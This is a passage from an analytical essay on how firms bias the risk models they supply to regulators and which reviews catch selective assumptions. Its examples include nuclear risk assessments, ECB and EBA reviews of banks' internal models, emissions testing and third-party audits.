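Adding the missing events would improve a PRA, but some researchers doubt that any list of events could support the resulting numbers. Downer and Ramana's *Empires built on sand* (2020) uses Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor as an example. The company's figures imply core damage about once in 2.4 million years of operation and a large release of radioactivity about once in 27 million.

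Engineers normally learn how reliable a machine is by watching it work, as airlines do with their engines, but a reactor's claimed core-damage frequency can't be checked this way. Showing with 95% confidence that the AP1000's frequency is no higher than claimed would take about 7 million reactor-years without a core-damage accident, or about 18,000 years for a fleet of 400 identical reactors.

Engineers must therefore work out the reliability from tests of parts and models of how the parts interact. Downer and Ramana argue that, as a result, even tiny doubts about the analysis can greatly change the estimate. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the analysis is right and a 1% chance that it has missed something and the true frequency is 1 in 10,000 a year. The overall frequency is then about 1.4 in a million a year, more than three times the claimed 0.42 in a million, and most of it comes from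 the chance that the analysis is wrong. Downer and Ramana add that gaps in engineers' understanding affect the design as well as the estimate, so a reactor that is hard to assess is also likely to be less safe than it looks.

A dispute inside the NRC illustrates the judgements involved. The AP1000's outer shield building consists of two types of prefabricated steel-and-concrete sections, and the type that makes up about 60% of its walls failed a standard test for brittleness. Westinghouse's facilities were too limited to carry out another of the tests on either type, so it relied on computer simulations instead. John Ma, a structural engineer at the agency, formally objected. The NRC replied that the failed test was not meant for such a new kind of structure and that the code containing it wasn't mandatory. Ma thought the novelty was a reason for more caution. The agency approved the design,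 saying it had no grounds to reject the simulations without specific evidence that they were materially wrong.

The accident record partly supports the doubts. Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima destroyed or badly damaged five reactor cores in roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. Counting Fukushima as a single accident gives about one per 6,700. Either rate is hundreds of times higher than the one estimated for the AP1000. But the reactors that failed were much older designs, and operators of many reactors from that generation claimed a risk nearer 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 a year. The record shows that the industry as a whole has been too optimistic, though it is weak evidence about one new design.

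Defenders of PRA can also answer that it has more important uses than producing an absolute number. Downer and Ramana report that leading specialists regard it as a way of comparing designs, although they think the NRC gives the public a different impression. A PRA can also draw attention to weak points that engineers had neglected. The first big US study, in 1975, found that small leaks and human error contributed more risk than the huge pipe breaks on which designers had concentrated. Four years later, a small leak and operators' mistakes led to the meltdown at Three Mile Island. An expert panel reviewing the study in 1978 said it had greatly understated its uncertainty, a criticism that Downer and Ramana cite, but the panel also recommended using its methods more widely.

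Abandoning probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) wouldn't prevent omissions either. TEPCO's main failure was in its design basis, the set of events that engineers chose for the plant to withstand. A PRA that gave the government panel's earthquake even a modest probability would have shown that it dominated the plant's total risk.

Risk comparisons are most trustworthy between two versions of the same plant, because whatever the analysts left out probably affects both about equally. The AP1000 and an older reactor differ too much for that. In an emergency the AP1000 relies on gravity and natural air flow for cooling, so it doesn't need many of the pumps and generators whose failures engineers have recorded for decades. It depends instead on a steel vessel exposed to moist air, and on inspectors finding any corrosion in time. The nuclear engineer Arnold Gundersen pointed out that inspectors at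 older plants had missed serious corrosion, including a spot at Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania where it had gone through the metal before anyone found it. The AP1000 may be safer, but part of its calculated advantage could come from replacing well-known failures with ones that engineers have had less time to discover.

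## Is permitted choice the usual way models are gamed?

Hamaoka, Fukushima and JPMorgan's trading losses became famous because something went wrong, so they are poor evidence about ordinary models. The claim that firms usually skew their models through permitted choices rather than false data holds only if bias is common in self-supplied models, the bias tends to favour the supplier, and permitted choices cause it more often than false data does. A critic could accept any one of these premises and reject the others.

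### How common is bias?

To show that bias is common, researchers have to compare suppliers' figures with outcomes or independent estimates, using a sample that includes models nobody suspected.

The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, has come fairly close to doing this. Its *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) describes 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks, covering nearly all the large banks that use internal models. The investigators recorded more than 5,800 deficiencies and rated about 30% severe. The ECB estimated that its corrections would raise the risk-weighted assets covered by these models by 12%, or about €275 billion. Under the basic 8% minimum capital requirement, the banks would need about €22 billion more capital.

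Some of the 12% reflects precaution rather than bias, because the ECB often imposed a limit where banks had too little data to support an estimate.

Every year the European Banking Authority compares banks' estimates with common benchmarks and asks supervisors to judge the differences. According to EBA (2026), supervisors in the latest exercise considered almost half of the estimates adequate. In several portfolios they judged about 10% to 13% to be too low without good reason, and they rarely judged more than 5% to be too high. Random errors would be too low about as often as too high, so the errors lean low, although supervisors may also look harder for low estimates because those are the dangerous ones. Unjustified low estimates are therefore common enough to matter, but still a minority.

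The same exercise contains some evidence against widespread bias, since banks' average PDs were higher than their average default rates over ten years in every class of loan. But this evidence is limited, because the ten years to 2024 included nothing like the 2008 crisis, and a regulatory PD is supposed to allow for bad years and include a safety margin. The EBA also noted that default rates on most retail loans had risen since 2022, in some cases faster than the PDs.

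Banks also estimate PDs for their published accounts. For mortgages, the median bank's accounting PD was only 63% of its regulatory PD, and the accounting PD was the higher of the two at only about a quarter of banks. We would expect it to be higher more often if banks were pushing their regulatory PDs down as far as they could. But regulatory PDs have floors and safety margins that accounting PDs lack, and banks also benefit from low accounting PDs, which let them set aside less money for bad loans.

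### Why do banks' risk weights differ?

Critics of internal models often point out that banks with similar businesses report very different risk weights. The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) investigated this with confidential data from more than 100 major banks. Among the 67 banks it could compare with the older rules, average credit risk weights ranged from 11% to 62%.

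The committee first gave every bank the industry's average risk weight for each type of asset, such as company or household loans, while keeping the bank's own mix of assets. Differences in mix accounted for about half of the variation. The rest came from differences within each type of asset, which the committee tentatively split about equally between real differences in risk and differences in practice. Real differences in assets therefore explain up to three quarters of the variation.

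Banks aren't responsible for all of the remaining quarter either. For example, national regulators applied different minimum levels of capital and let banks keep some of their loans on the standard approach. The committee estimated that these two practices accounted for about 3% and 5% of the variation.

Another study, by the European regulator, could explain only half of the variation by balance sheets and regulation. It suggested that banks' own methods might be responsible for the other half, according to GlobalCapital's *Bank models create half of all RWA variation, says EBA*. This may conflict less with the Basel Committee's result than it appears to, because the Committee also explained only about half by asset mix, and the extra quarter depends on its tentative division of the rest.

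The Basel study is good evidence that a low risk weight usually isn't a sign of gaming. But it measured differences between banks, so it wouldn't show a bias they all share. If every bank understated its risk by a fifth, the relative differences between them would stay the same.

This also limits the committee's other test, in which 32 banks reported their estimates for the same governments, banks and companies. The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier but disagreed about how risky they were. If each bank had used the median bank's risk weights, the capital ratios of 22 would have moved by less than one percentage point from 10%, and those of the outliers by up to two. Because the test compares each bank with the median, about half the banks have to fall on each side, and the test can't detect an error that they all share. The committee warns that nobody knows the true level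 of risk.

### Did the stress tests hold up?

Stress tests are hard to check because the recessions they assume rarely happen. Philippon, Pessarossi and Camara (2017), in *Backtesting European Stress Tests*, checked the EU's 2014 test using each bank's projections of its loan losses, by country, under a mild scenario and a severe one. From these, they estimated how strongly each bank's losses respond to growth, inflation and unemployment. They then entered the actual figures for each economy and compared the predicted losses with the losses the banks reported.

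On average, banks reported about one extra euro of losses for each extra euro the method predicted, and the results did not favour large or state-owned banks. The scenarios were also not too gentle on countries with weak banks. This is counter-evidence, because the banks supplied the projections and had a strong incentive to make them look good.

The study has several limits. Philippon and colleagues left out 32 banks that had received state support and were restructuring, which may have had the strongest reasons for optimism. The "actual" losses were the provisions that banks chose to report, so a bank that was slow to admit its bad loans would have looked accurate. The predictions were close to the median loss but missed the average, because some banks lost much more than predicted. Growth in 2014 and 2015 was slightly better than in the mild scenario, so the study could not show whether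 the projections would have held in a deep recession.

Philippon and colleagues did find that projections understated losses in countries with weaker banking systems, most clearly in Italy. The 2011 test, over which the ECB had less control, was also worse, with a mild scenario that proved too optimistic. The good result of 2014 may not have lasted, since Niepmann and Stebunovs used the same method to show how model changes offset the harsher scenarios of 2016. The backtest shows that self-supplied models can be accurate on average under close supervision, but it does not show that they usually are.

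### Scarce data, optimism and the supplier's interest

An honest bank can underestimate defaults because bad years are rare. Suppose 0.5% of borrowers default in a normal year and 3% in a crisis year, and one year in 25 is a crisis. The long-run average is 0.6%. A bank with ten years of records has a two-thirds chance (0.96 to the power of 10) of having seen no crisis, and will then estimate 0.5%. With five years of records, the chance is more than four fifths.

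Errors like this don't cancel out between banks. All the banks in a country go through the same ten years, so two times out of three a researcher would find that every one of them was too optimistic. Their estimates would be right on average over many decades, but nobody has that much data on a new model.

Ordinary optimism is harder to rule out, because the confidence that leads a lender to play down past defaults presumably also led it to make the loans.

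To separate these explanations from self-interest, researchers need a case where the supplier's stake changes but the thing being modelled stays the same. Behn and colleagues found one by comparing German banks' PDs for the same firm. The PDs were lower when capital depended on them, which scarce data can't explain.

The switch to the new EU test procedure briefly rewarded carmakers for high CO2 figures instead of low ones, and some seem to have inflated theirs. Optimism about their own cars wouldn't explain this, because it would lead to low figures under either procedure.

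The evidence is much thinner in the other two sectors:

| Sector | Is bias common? | Does it follow the supplier's interest? |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | In a sizeable minority of estimates, according to supervisors | Strong evidence from PDs for the same firm |
| Carmakers | Yes, according to fuel records and meters from millions of cars | Strong evidence from the growth of the gap after 2007 |
| Offset developers | Probably, though its size depends on the critics' own assumptions | Weak evidence, since a developer may just have used the rulebook's default |
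| Nuclear operators | Unknown, because core damage is too rare to test the figures | A few cases, which came to light through accidents, lawsuits or whistleblowers |

### Why is the share of falsification so hard to count?

Even in banking and carmaking, this evidence shows the size and direction of the bias but not how it arose. To compare how common permitted choices and false data are, an investigator would have to sort cases into those two kinds, and many fit neither.

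The ECB found that some banks calculated their long-run default rate by dividing all defaults in a period by all borrowers, when the rules require the average of the yearly rates. In its example, a bank grows quickly over seven years while its yearly default rate falls from 5.0% to 2.3%. The required average is 3.1%, but the bank's method gives 2.7% because most of its borrowers joined in the milder years. The method breaks the rules, so it isn't a permitted assumption. But the records are true, and an analyst could sincerely think every borrower should count equally. The ECB attributes some of its findings to unclear rules and to national differences in how people had understood them.

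Reuters' *ECB finds top euro zone banks underreport risk* (2021) described the same 12% as "underreporting", which could easily have given readers a different impression. Neither that word nor the ECB's count of deficiencies shows how many of the errors were intentional.

Sometimes a choice becomes permitted or forbidden only when a reviewer looks at it. In another of the ECB's invented examples, a bank's default rate is 1.6% over 2005 to 2017 but 0.8% over the last five years of that period, and five years is the legal minimum. Three banks could have submitted the same number and been treated differently. A bank that could justify its period could keep it, a bank with a reasonable choice but poor paperwork had to document it better, and a bank with no good reason had to change it.

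The two kinds of gaming are also recorded differently. Falsification is often a crime, so the people involved hide it, but its discovery leads to investigations, headlines and perhaps a trial. A permitted choice is usually described in the model's documentation, where reviewers can read it, but hardly anyone records it as gaming. A count based on court cases will therefore include almost nothing but falsification, while one based on supervisors' reviews will include mostly questionable modelling.

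Suppose a regulator's files list P permitted choices made for their result and F falsifications. If the files capture a share p of the first kind and a share f of the second, the true ratio of permitted choices to falsifications is

(P ÷ p) ÷ (F ÷ f)

Suppose the files list 90 selective but permitted choices and 10 falsifications. If reviewers recognise 60% of the selective choices but only 5% of the falsifications, the true numbers are 150 and 200, so falsification is more common. If they recognise 30% and 50%, the true numbers are 300 and 20, so permitted choice is more common. The files can't show which case is right, because nobody knows the recognition rates, p and f, for any of the four sectors.

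Some cases also change category. Anyone counting in 2024 would have classed Hamaoka's 225 waves as an ordinary modelling choice, because the whistleblower had not yet come forward.

The answer may also depend on whether "usual" means most firms, most submissions or most of the total error. Hamaoka could count as one dishonest company or as at least 208 improper cases. A generous default for cookstoves is a single line in a rulebook, but it can inflate the credits of every project that uses it.

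Properly measuring the share of bias that comes from falsification would require a random sample of submissions, the original records to check for false data, and each firm's discarded versions of its model. The ECB had some of this access, and its credit investigations checked data quality. But those checks looked at how well banks managed their data, and the ECB graded its findings by severity, not by whether anyone meant to mislead. Neither the ECB's review nor the EBA's annual exercise measures this share, and the academic studies of banks, cars and offsets don't either.

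### What can permitted choices do on their own?

The evidence does support the weaker claim that permitted choices are enough to produce a large bias, as in the ECB's halved default rate or the official CO2 figures of plug-in hybrids. So an auditor who verifies every input and finds no false data has learned little about whether the result is biased.

There is also reason to expect permitted choices to be more common than falsified data, though this is an argument and not a measurement. A firm that falsifies data needs its staff to keep a secret and risks prosecution, whereas a firm that picks a favourable window can defend the choice openly. A firm that wants to game its model would therefore do better to use up the permitted options first.

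Chubu's staff seem to have done something like this, since they started rigging sets of waves only after repeating the procedure had stopped working. If other firms behave the same way, falsification will be most common where the rules leave little choice and pressure for a particular result is strong. Stricter rules could then reduce the total bias while raising the share that comes from fraud.

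## Which reviews of a model detect selective assumptions?

A bank's own validators are usually the first people outside the development team to examine a new model. In the United States, they long followed SR 11-7, guidance that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued in 2011. Banks that followed it tested whether a model made sense in principle, monitored it in use and compared its predictions with actual outcomes. They also had to show "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts with enough independence and standing to get a model changed.

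The agencies replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the three kinds of test and the idea of effective challenge. Validators still assess and document a model's main assumptions, the developers' judgements and their choice of data.

### Reading the file

A validator who works this way can catch a bad reason. A bank that leaves a financial crisis out of its default data has to explain why, and an expert can reject the explanation. But the validator sees only one version of the model and the arguments for it. If the invented bank files the lowest of its 20 estimates, 0.72%, and gives a sound argument for each choice, its file will look the same as one from a bank that ran the model once.

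The revised guidance mentions comparing alternative assumptions only as something that testing "may include", and the developers can do that testing themselves. It also describes the inventory banks commonly keep of models in use or under development. The 19 discarded versions are arguably in neither group, so no one has to list them.

The 2026 guidance is looser than SR 11-7 in some respects. Under SR 11-7, validators were generally supposed to have no stake in whether a model passed. The 2026 version still calls for objective challengers, but it ties the quality of validation to the rigour of the review rather than to how the bank organises it. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for ignoring the guidance, though they can still act on illegal or unsafe practices. Generative and agentic AI models are out of scope, and OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announces a coming request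 for information on how banks use them.

Europe has more evidence on how internal validation performs. In its review of internal models, the ECB examined how 55 banks governed their credit models and sent all 55 letters about practices that fell short of its expectations. It also issued 45 formal findings to 21 of them. Internal validation accounted for 14 of the findings, more than any other subject. Some banks had not made their validators properly independent.

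In the ecology study, peer reviewers rated extreme analyses about as highly as ordinary ones, so better validators might not solve the problem. Japan's regulator spent about nine years reviewing Hamaoka's documents but learned of the wave selection from a whistleblower.

### Who pays the verifier?

Many regulators rely on outside verifiers but often let the firm choose and pay them, so a strict verifier risks losing customers. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different arrangement in Gujarat, India, where heavily polluting factories must commission a yearly environmental audit.

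The existing rules limited an audit firm to three years in a row with the same factory and allowed the regulator to strike off auditors who filed false reports. But factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. Duflo and colleagues put about half of them under new rules:

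- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the repeat readings earned more, from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees per audit.

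Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit in 29% of audits, and many of these readings fell just below it. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to make such false reports. The difference remained when the researchers compared the same audit firm's work under both sets of rules, so the experiment hadn't simply attracted more honest firms. The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants, which faced the heaviest penalties.

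This evidence is unusually good because the researchers assigned the factories at random and measured pollution themselves about six months after the last audits. They introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed, although other evidence suggests the accuracy payments helped.

The auditors in Gujarat falsified their readings, and a repeat reading could expose this because a chimney emits a definite amount of sulphur dioxide. A probability of default can't be checked against a second reading, and two honest reviewers can disagree about whether a five-year data window is long enough. Paying reviewers to agree with each other might even discourage a reviewer who notices something unusual from reporting it.

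Random assignment of reviewers should still help with permitted assumptions, because it stops a firm from shopping for a lenient reviewer. Suppose 30% of qualified reviewers would honestly accept a doubtful window. A firm assigned one reviewer at random has a 30% chance of approval, but a firm that can sound out five has an 83% chance of finding at least one who agrees (1 − 0.7⁵). Random assignment may matter most for carbon offsets, which Duflo and colleagues list among the markets where the audited firm chooses and pays its auditor.

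### Giving every bank the same loans

Supervisors can also ask all banks to estimate the risk of the same borrowers, so that real differences between their loans don't affect the comparison. The Basel Committee did this with 32 banks and identified a few outliers.

But if most banks share a bias, the test can flag the careful ones instead. Suppose ten banks lend to similar customers. Nine leave a crisis out of their data and report a PD of 0.6%, while the tenth includes it and reports 1.0%. The median is 0.6%, so the tenth bank is the outlier. Its supervisor wouldn't order it to lower its estimate, but its shareholders might ask why it needs more capital than its rivals.

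The European Banking Authority's yearly comparison is harder to interpret, because it uses the banks' own loans. To see whether real risk explained the differences in PDs, the EBA sorted banks into four groups by their default rates over the past ten years. Average PDs generally rose with default rates, as they should, but the groups' PDs overlapped widely. For company loans, the amount of collateral explained only 15% of the variation in banks' average estimates of loss given default (LGD). The EBA suspects that banks use different lengths of data, safety margins and calibration methods, and plans to study these over the next few years.

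Banks' estimates have moved closer together, perhaps partly because regulators have been standardising their methods. In 2015, nearly all banks' average probabilities of default for company loans fell within a band 3.5 percentage points wide, which had narrowed to 2.5 points by 2025. The middle half of banks hardly moved, so the change came from the extremes. That is probably an improvement, but it isn't evidence that the middle estimates are accurate.

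Finding an outlier also doesn't achieve much unless someone follows it up. When the EBA asked supervisors how they had used the latest results, in 49% of the answers they said they had not used them to identify new underestimates. The EBA's explanation is that supervisors were in many cases already dealing with the problems by other means.

### Sending in inspectors

The ECB's Targeted Review of Internal Models went much further. Inspectors visited the banks between 2017 and 2019, and 161 of the 200 investigations concerned credit risk, according to the ECB's *FAQ on the Targeted Review of Internal Models*. The inspectors used the same data requests and inspection methods at every bank. The ECB and a national supervisor that had not taken part in the visit checked each draft report for consistency.

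For loans to households and small businesses, 67% of the investigations found at least one serious problem with the PDs, and 95% of those that reviewed LGDs found one there. But in more than 70% of cases, inspectors found nothing serious in how banks had calculated their yearly and long-run default rates, and the ECB generally allowed banks to keep using their models.

The 12% increase in risk-weighted assets was spread very unevenly across investigations. The ECB's decisions raised the risk-weighted assets under review by 10% in the median investigation but by 26% on average, so a minority of cases must have involved very large corrections. The median bank's main capital ratio fell by about half a percentage point.

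The review was less effective against permitted assumptions than one might conclude from these figures. The ECB tended to order banks to change their method where the rules were specific, as in the calculation of default rates. But where banks were free to design their own approach, it often told them to analyse, document and justify it, so a bank could keep a selective choice if it had a decent argument for it.

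The ECB could do little about some choices, such as the discount rate in one of its invented examples. A borrower defaults on a loan of €100, and the bank recovers €20 after two years, €10 after three and €5 after four. Money that arrives later is worth less, so the bank has to discount it. At 5.5% a year, the recoveries are worth €30.52 and the loss given default (LGD) is 69.5%, but at 2% the LGD is only 66.7%. Since required capital is proportional to LGD, the lower rate reduces the capital the bank needs by about 4%. Until 2022, the European guidelines on choosing the rate did not bind banks, so the ECB could only recommend that a bank consider them.

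The banks' remedies can also involve judgement. The ECB said it couldn't estimate in advance how its orders would affect capital in full, because that depended on how each bank chose to comply. Meanwhile, it restricted the use of many models, sometimes by imposing minimum values.

The project took five years, and the ECB still couldn't inspect every credit model. But its inspectors saw the data and methods behind the estimates, which a comparison of final figures can't show.

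### Building a second model

A regulator can avoid some of the firm's choices by using its own model. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) model for each operating reactor. Idaho National Laboratory builds these models to a standard pattern, and the NRC uses them to judge how serious an incident or inspection finding was. They rely heavily on industry-wide failure rates, which makes it harder for an operator to influence the result by choosing favourable data for its own pumps.

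The NRC's model of a plant is not fully independent of the operator's, because the NRC's analysts need the operator's information about the plant and compare their results with the operator's analysis. The two models can also share an assumption. At Indian Point, the NRC's staff defended the clean-up defaults that Entergy had used, so an NRC model would probably have used them too.

England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which decides whether the health service should fund new drugs, gives this job to universities. The drug's manufacturer submits a model of its costs and benefits, and an independent academic group examines it, corrects errors and reruns it with other assumptions. The main result is usually

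cost per QALY = extra cost ÷ extra QALYs

A QALY (quality-adjusted life year) is a year of life in good health, or its equivalent.

Suppose a drug costs £30,000 more per patient than the existing treatment, and the trial lasted two years. If the company assumes that the benefit lasts for life, patients might gain 1.5 QALYs each, which works out at £20,000 per QALY. If the academic group assumes that the benefit fades after five years, they might gain 0.75, which works out at £40,000. The trial is too short to show which assumption is right. But because the company has to submit a working model and not just a report, the group can change the assumption and show the committee how the cost per QALY changes.

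In a 2005 *British Medical Journal* paper, Alec Miners and colleagues compared the estimates that manufacturers and university groups gave NICE for the same treatments. The manufacturers' cost per QALY was significantly lower on average, so the gap tends to favour the company. The comparison doesn't show which side was closer to the truth, and academic groups may lean towards caution.

Comparison with a second model also gives only weak evidence about a single submission. In the invented bank example, defensible PDs scatter around 1.0% with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, so the difference between two honest estimates has a standard deviation of 0.21 points. The bank's 0.72% is on average 0.28 points below the regulator's estimate. Two honest analysts would produce a gap at least that large, in that direction, about 9% of the time.

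Repeated comparisons are much more revealing. If the bank files the lowest of 20 estimates for each of ten unrelated portfolios, the average gap is still 0.28, but the average gap for honest estimates has a standard deviation of only 0.07. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 10,000 attempts. The regulator still wouldn't know whether the bank had searched for low estimates or was honestly optimistic every time, but it could correct the bias in either case.

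### Hunting for assumptions

It takes less work to test the firm's own model with sensitivity analysis, which means changing the model's inputs to see how much the result changes. A common version changes one input at a time, which can badly understate the combined effect of several choices. In the cookstove example, raising any one factor by a third increases the credits by a third, but raising three factors each by a third gives almost 2.4 times as many credits.

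The shortfall grows with the number of assumptions, as Andrea Saltelli and Paola Annoni showed in 2010. Suppose a model has ten, each of which can vary from −1 to 1 around its central value. An analyst who changes one at a time stays within a distance of 1 from the centre. That region fills only 0.25% of the space of possible combinations, compared with 79% for a model with two assumptions. The analyst can explore the rest by varying all the assumptions at once, which takes more runs but is seldom difficult.

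Varying the inputs can't reveal something that the model leaves out. If the nuclear operator's table has no row for a flood over the sea wall, changing the figures in the other rows won't add one. In 2013, the statistician Saltelli and colleagues proposed a wider check called "sensitivity auditing". The second of its seven rules is to look for assumptions, including those that the modellers never wrote down. Other rules include checking whether anyone has made the uncertainty look smaller or larger than it is, and asking whether the model answers the right question.

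New York's attorney general did something similar at Indian Point when his team asked where the clean-up cost figures came from. Comparing applicants would have found nothing, because they had all used the same defaults. The question was simple, but someone with a reason to ask it had to press for years.

The evidence for sensitivity auditing consists mostly of cases like this one, chosen because the audit found something. Nobody seems to have tested it as Duflo and colleagues tested environmental audits, by giving the method to some reviewers and not others. An audit's findings also depend on the auditor's imagination and motives, and a hostile auditor can find a doubtful assumption in any model. Like the other reviews of a finished model, sensitivity auditing can show that a choice matters but not that the firm made the choice for that reason.

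### Can a regulator look too hard?

A regulator could instead demand to see every version that the firm has run, but Leitner and Yilmaz (2019) argue in *Regulating a model* that this can backfire. A bank that expects the regulator to find all its models may build fewer of them, which leaves both the bank and the regulator with less information.

Their working paper, *Regulating a Model* (2016), illustrates this with a bank that may invest 1 in a project that pays 2 or nothing. The bank has 1 in cash and owes 1 to its creditors. The project's chance of success and the value of the bank's other assets depend on which of four equally likely states the world is in:

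| State | Chance of success | Value of other assets | Project's net value | Shareholders' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 0.3 | −0.8 | −0.17 |
| B | 40% | 0.3 | −0.2 | +0.22 |
| C | 40% | 0.8 | −0.2 | −0.08 |
| D | 80% | 1.0 | +0.6 | +0.60 |

The shareholders' gain differs from the project's net value because creditors bear part of the loss if the project fails. In state B the project destroys value, but the shareholders still want to try it because the creditors lose 0.7 if it fails. The regulator wants the bank to invest only in state D.

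The bank can build a coarse model, which shows only whether the state is A, or a detailed one, which identifies the state exactly. If the regulator sees everything, the detailed model leads to approval only in state D, which is worth 0.15 to the shareholders on average (0.6 × 0.25). With the coarse model alone, the regulator approves the project whenever the state isn't A, because B, C and D together have a positive average value. The bank then invests in all three states, which is worth 0.185 to the shareholders on average, so it builds only the coarse model.

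If the regulator promises not to look for the detailed model, the bank builds both models and shows the regulator the coarse one. The bank uses the detailed model privately to avoid state C, where its shareholders would also lose. The regulator is better off because the project's expected value rises from 0.05 to 0.10.

Partial monitoring does even better. The bank risks losing its 0.22 in state B if the regulator finds the detailed model, but gains 0.08 by avoiding state C. It will therefore build the detailed model if the chance of discovery is at most 0.08 ÷ 0.22, or about 36%. At that chance, the expected value is about 0.12, compared with 0.15 under perfect regulation.

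Monitoring less helps the regulator only in some cases. If the bank owes 0.8 instead of 1, its shareholders have less to gain from the creditors' losses, and the bank builds the detailed model even under full monitoring, so the regulator should look at everything. Leitner and Yilmaz find that heavy monitoring is best when the bank gains either a lot or very little from having more information, and that monitoring less can be better only in between. When the bank gains very little, it learns less if closely watched, but the regulator would have to look so rarely to change this that it is better off seeing whatever information there is.

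The theory also leaves out much of what makes selective choice a problem. It assumes that the bank can make its models coarse or detailed but not biased, and that the regulator can commit in advance to how often it will review them. Banks need good models for their own lending and trading, which may be reason enough to build them. The paper doesn't measure how much less real banks would learn.

Its warning applies only where the extra versions contain information. A bank that fears disclosure might not test how its borrowers would fare in a deep recession, and would lose useful information as a result. But Chubu's thousands of waves for a given earthquake differed mainly in their random numbers. If a rule requiring the company to disclose them all had led its staff to stop at 20, they would have learned almost as much about the shaking at Hamaoka.

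## Do outcome checks, fixed values and floors work better?

A reviewer who asks why a bank chose a five-year data window will usually get a plausible answer. A regulator can use checks that don't depend on that answer, such as comparing the model's forecasts with actual outcomes, measuring the quantity directly, setting the doubtful value itself, or imposing a minimum on the final figure.

### Scoring a bank's daily forecasts

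A backtest works best where results arrive often, as they do in trading. Supervisors count a bank's exceptions, the days on which it lost more than its 1% value-at-risk, over the last 250 trading days. The Basel Committee sorts the count into three zones, each with a number by which the bank multiplies its measured risk to get its capital requirement:

| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier |
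|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 1.50 |
| Amber | 5 to 9 | 1.70 to 1.92 |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 |

An accurate model has about an 11% chance of leaving the green zone through bad luck. If losses exceed the forecast on 2% of days instead of 1%, the model still has a 44% chance of staying green and only a 3% chance of turning red. One year of trading is therefore enough to detect large errors in a model, but not modest ones.

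The penalty still removes much of the reward for understating risk. Suppose daily results follow a normal distribution and a bank scales its risk figure down by 10%. It will have more exceptions, so its multiplier will rise on average, and its expected requirement will fall by about 4%, not 10%. But the highest multiplier is only a third above the lowest, so the multiplier alone can't cancel an understatement of more than a quarter, and the supervisor would have to reject the model in that case.

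When backtesting results fall in the amber zone, the bank's explanations matter again. *Statistical considerations in defining the backtesting zones*, the Saudi central bank's (SAMA's) version of the Basel text, explains that either an accurate or an inaccurate model could produce such results, and encourages the bank to present more information before the supervisor acts.

Estimates of loan defaults are harder to check against outcomes, because a loan book produces only one default rate a year. In the earlier example of five mild years and two bad ones, the yearly default rate has a standard deviation of 0.63 points around its 1.0% average. A bank that files 0.72% understates the average by 0.28 points, but after seven years the standard error of the average is 0.24 points, nearly as large as the gap. The gap would take about 20 years to reach two standard errors, even if each year were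 independent of the others, which it isn't.

### Why quiet years prove little

Suppose a nuclear operator claims that its plant will have a serious accident once in 100,000 years, and the plant then runs for 40 years without one. If accidents happen at a constant rate of λ a year,

P(no accident in t years) = e^(−λt)

If the operator's claim of one accident in 100,000 years is right, the probability of 40 years without an accident is 0.9996. If the true rate is 100 times higher, at one accident in 1,000 years, the probability is still 0.96. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely would, after those 40 years, put the chance that the operator is right at 51%.

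An accident would be much more informative, since it is about 98 times as likely under the higher rate, but by then the check would be too late. Pooling the records of many plants gives more evidence, but it tests the average plant, not the one whose operator is applying for a licence.

Regulators can check the parts of the analysis that deal with common events against what happens. The invented plant in the risk-assessment example loses grid power 0.03 times a year, so 100 such plants would have about 120 losses in 40 years, enough to check the rate to within about 20%. This doesn't work for the flood over the sea wall, because the operator never listed it and so gave no forecast to check. At a rate of one flood in 1,000 years, there is also a 96% chance that a plant won't have one in 40 years.

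### Measuring cars on the road

Regulators can measure car exhaust directly instead of relying on a forecast. In the EU's Real Driving Emissions test, a technician fixes a portable analyser to the exhaust pipe and drives for 90 to 120 minutes in town, on country roads and on a motorway. The EU began to enforce limits on these trips in September 2017 for newly approved models, and two years later for all new cars. Taped seams and low roller settings don't help in this test, because the car faces real air resistance on the road.

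The limits cover nitrogen oxides and the number of particles. In 2014 the ICCT tested 15 modern diesels on the road and found that they emitted on average about seven times the EU's newest limit for nitrogen oxides. Roadside sensors in European cities have since recorded far lower emissions from diesels approved under the on-road test. The test probably isn't the only reason, since the Volkswagen scandal also frightened carmakers in those years, but the test did force them to make their exhaust treatment work outside the laboratory.

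The test keeps some allowances:

- Margin over the limit. The laboratory limit for diesels is 80 mg of nitrogen oxides per kilometre. At first a car could emit 2.1 times that on the road (168 mg), and later 1.43 times (114 mg). Since 2023 the factor for newly approved models has been 1.1 (88 mg). The margin is supposed to cover errors in the portable analysers.
- Weather and altitude. For the part of a trip driven in frost, the rules divide the reading by 1.6. Below −7°C the test doesn't apply at all, and it doesn't apply on high mountain roads either.
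- Choice of trip. Within the permitted range, a carmaker can prepare for approval on a mild day and a smooth route. Authorities can repeat the test later on cars already in use, which makes this less rewarding.

Paris, Brussels and Madrid sued over the margin, and in 2018 an EU court agreed that the European Commission had no power to loosen the limit in this way. A higher court set the judgment aside in 2022 because the cities had no standing to sue. Carmakers had less freedom than before, and the dispute was now over a number that the regulator chose.

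The analysers also record CO2, but no on-road limit applies to it. The official CO2 figure still comes from the laboratory, so on-road testing doesn't close the gap described earlier, which reached 39% for cars from 2017.

### Values that the regulator sets

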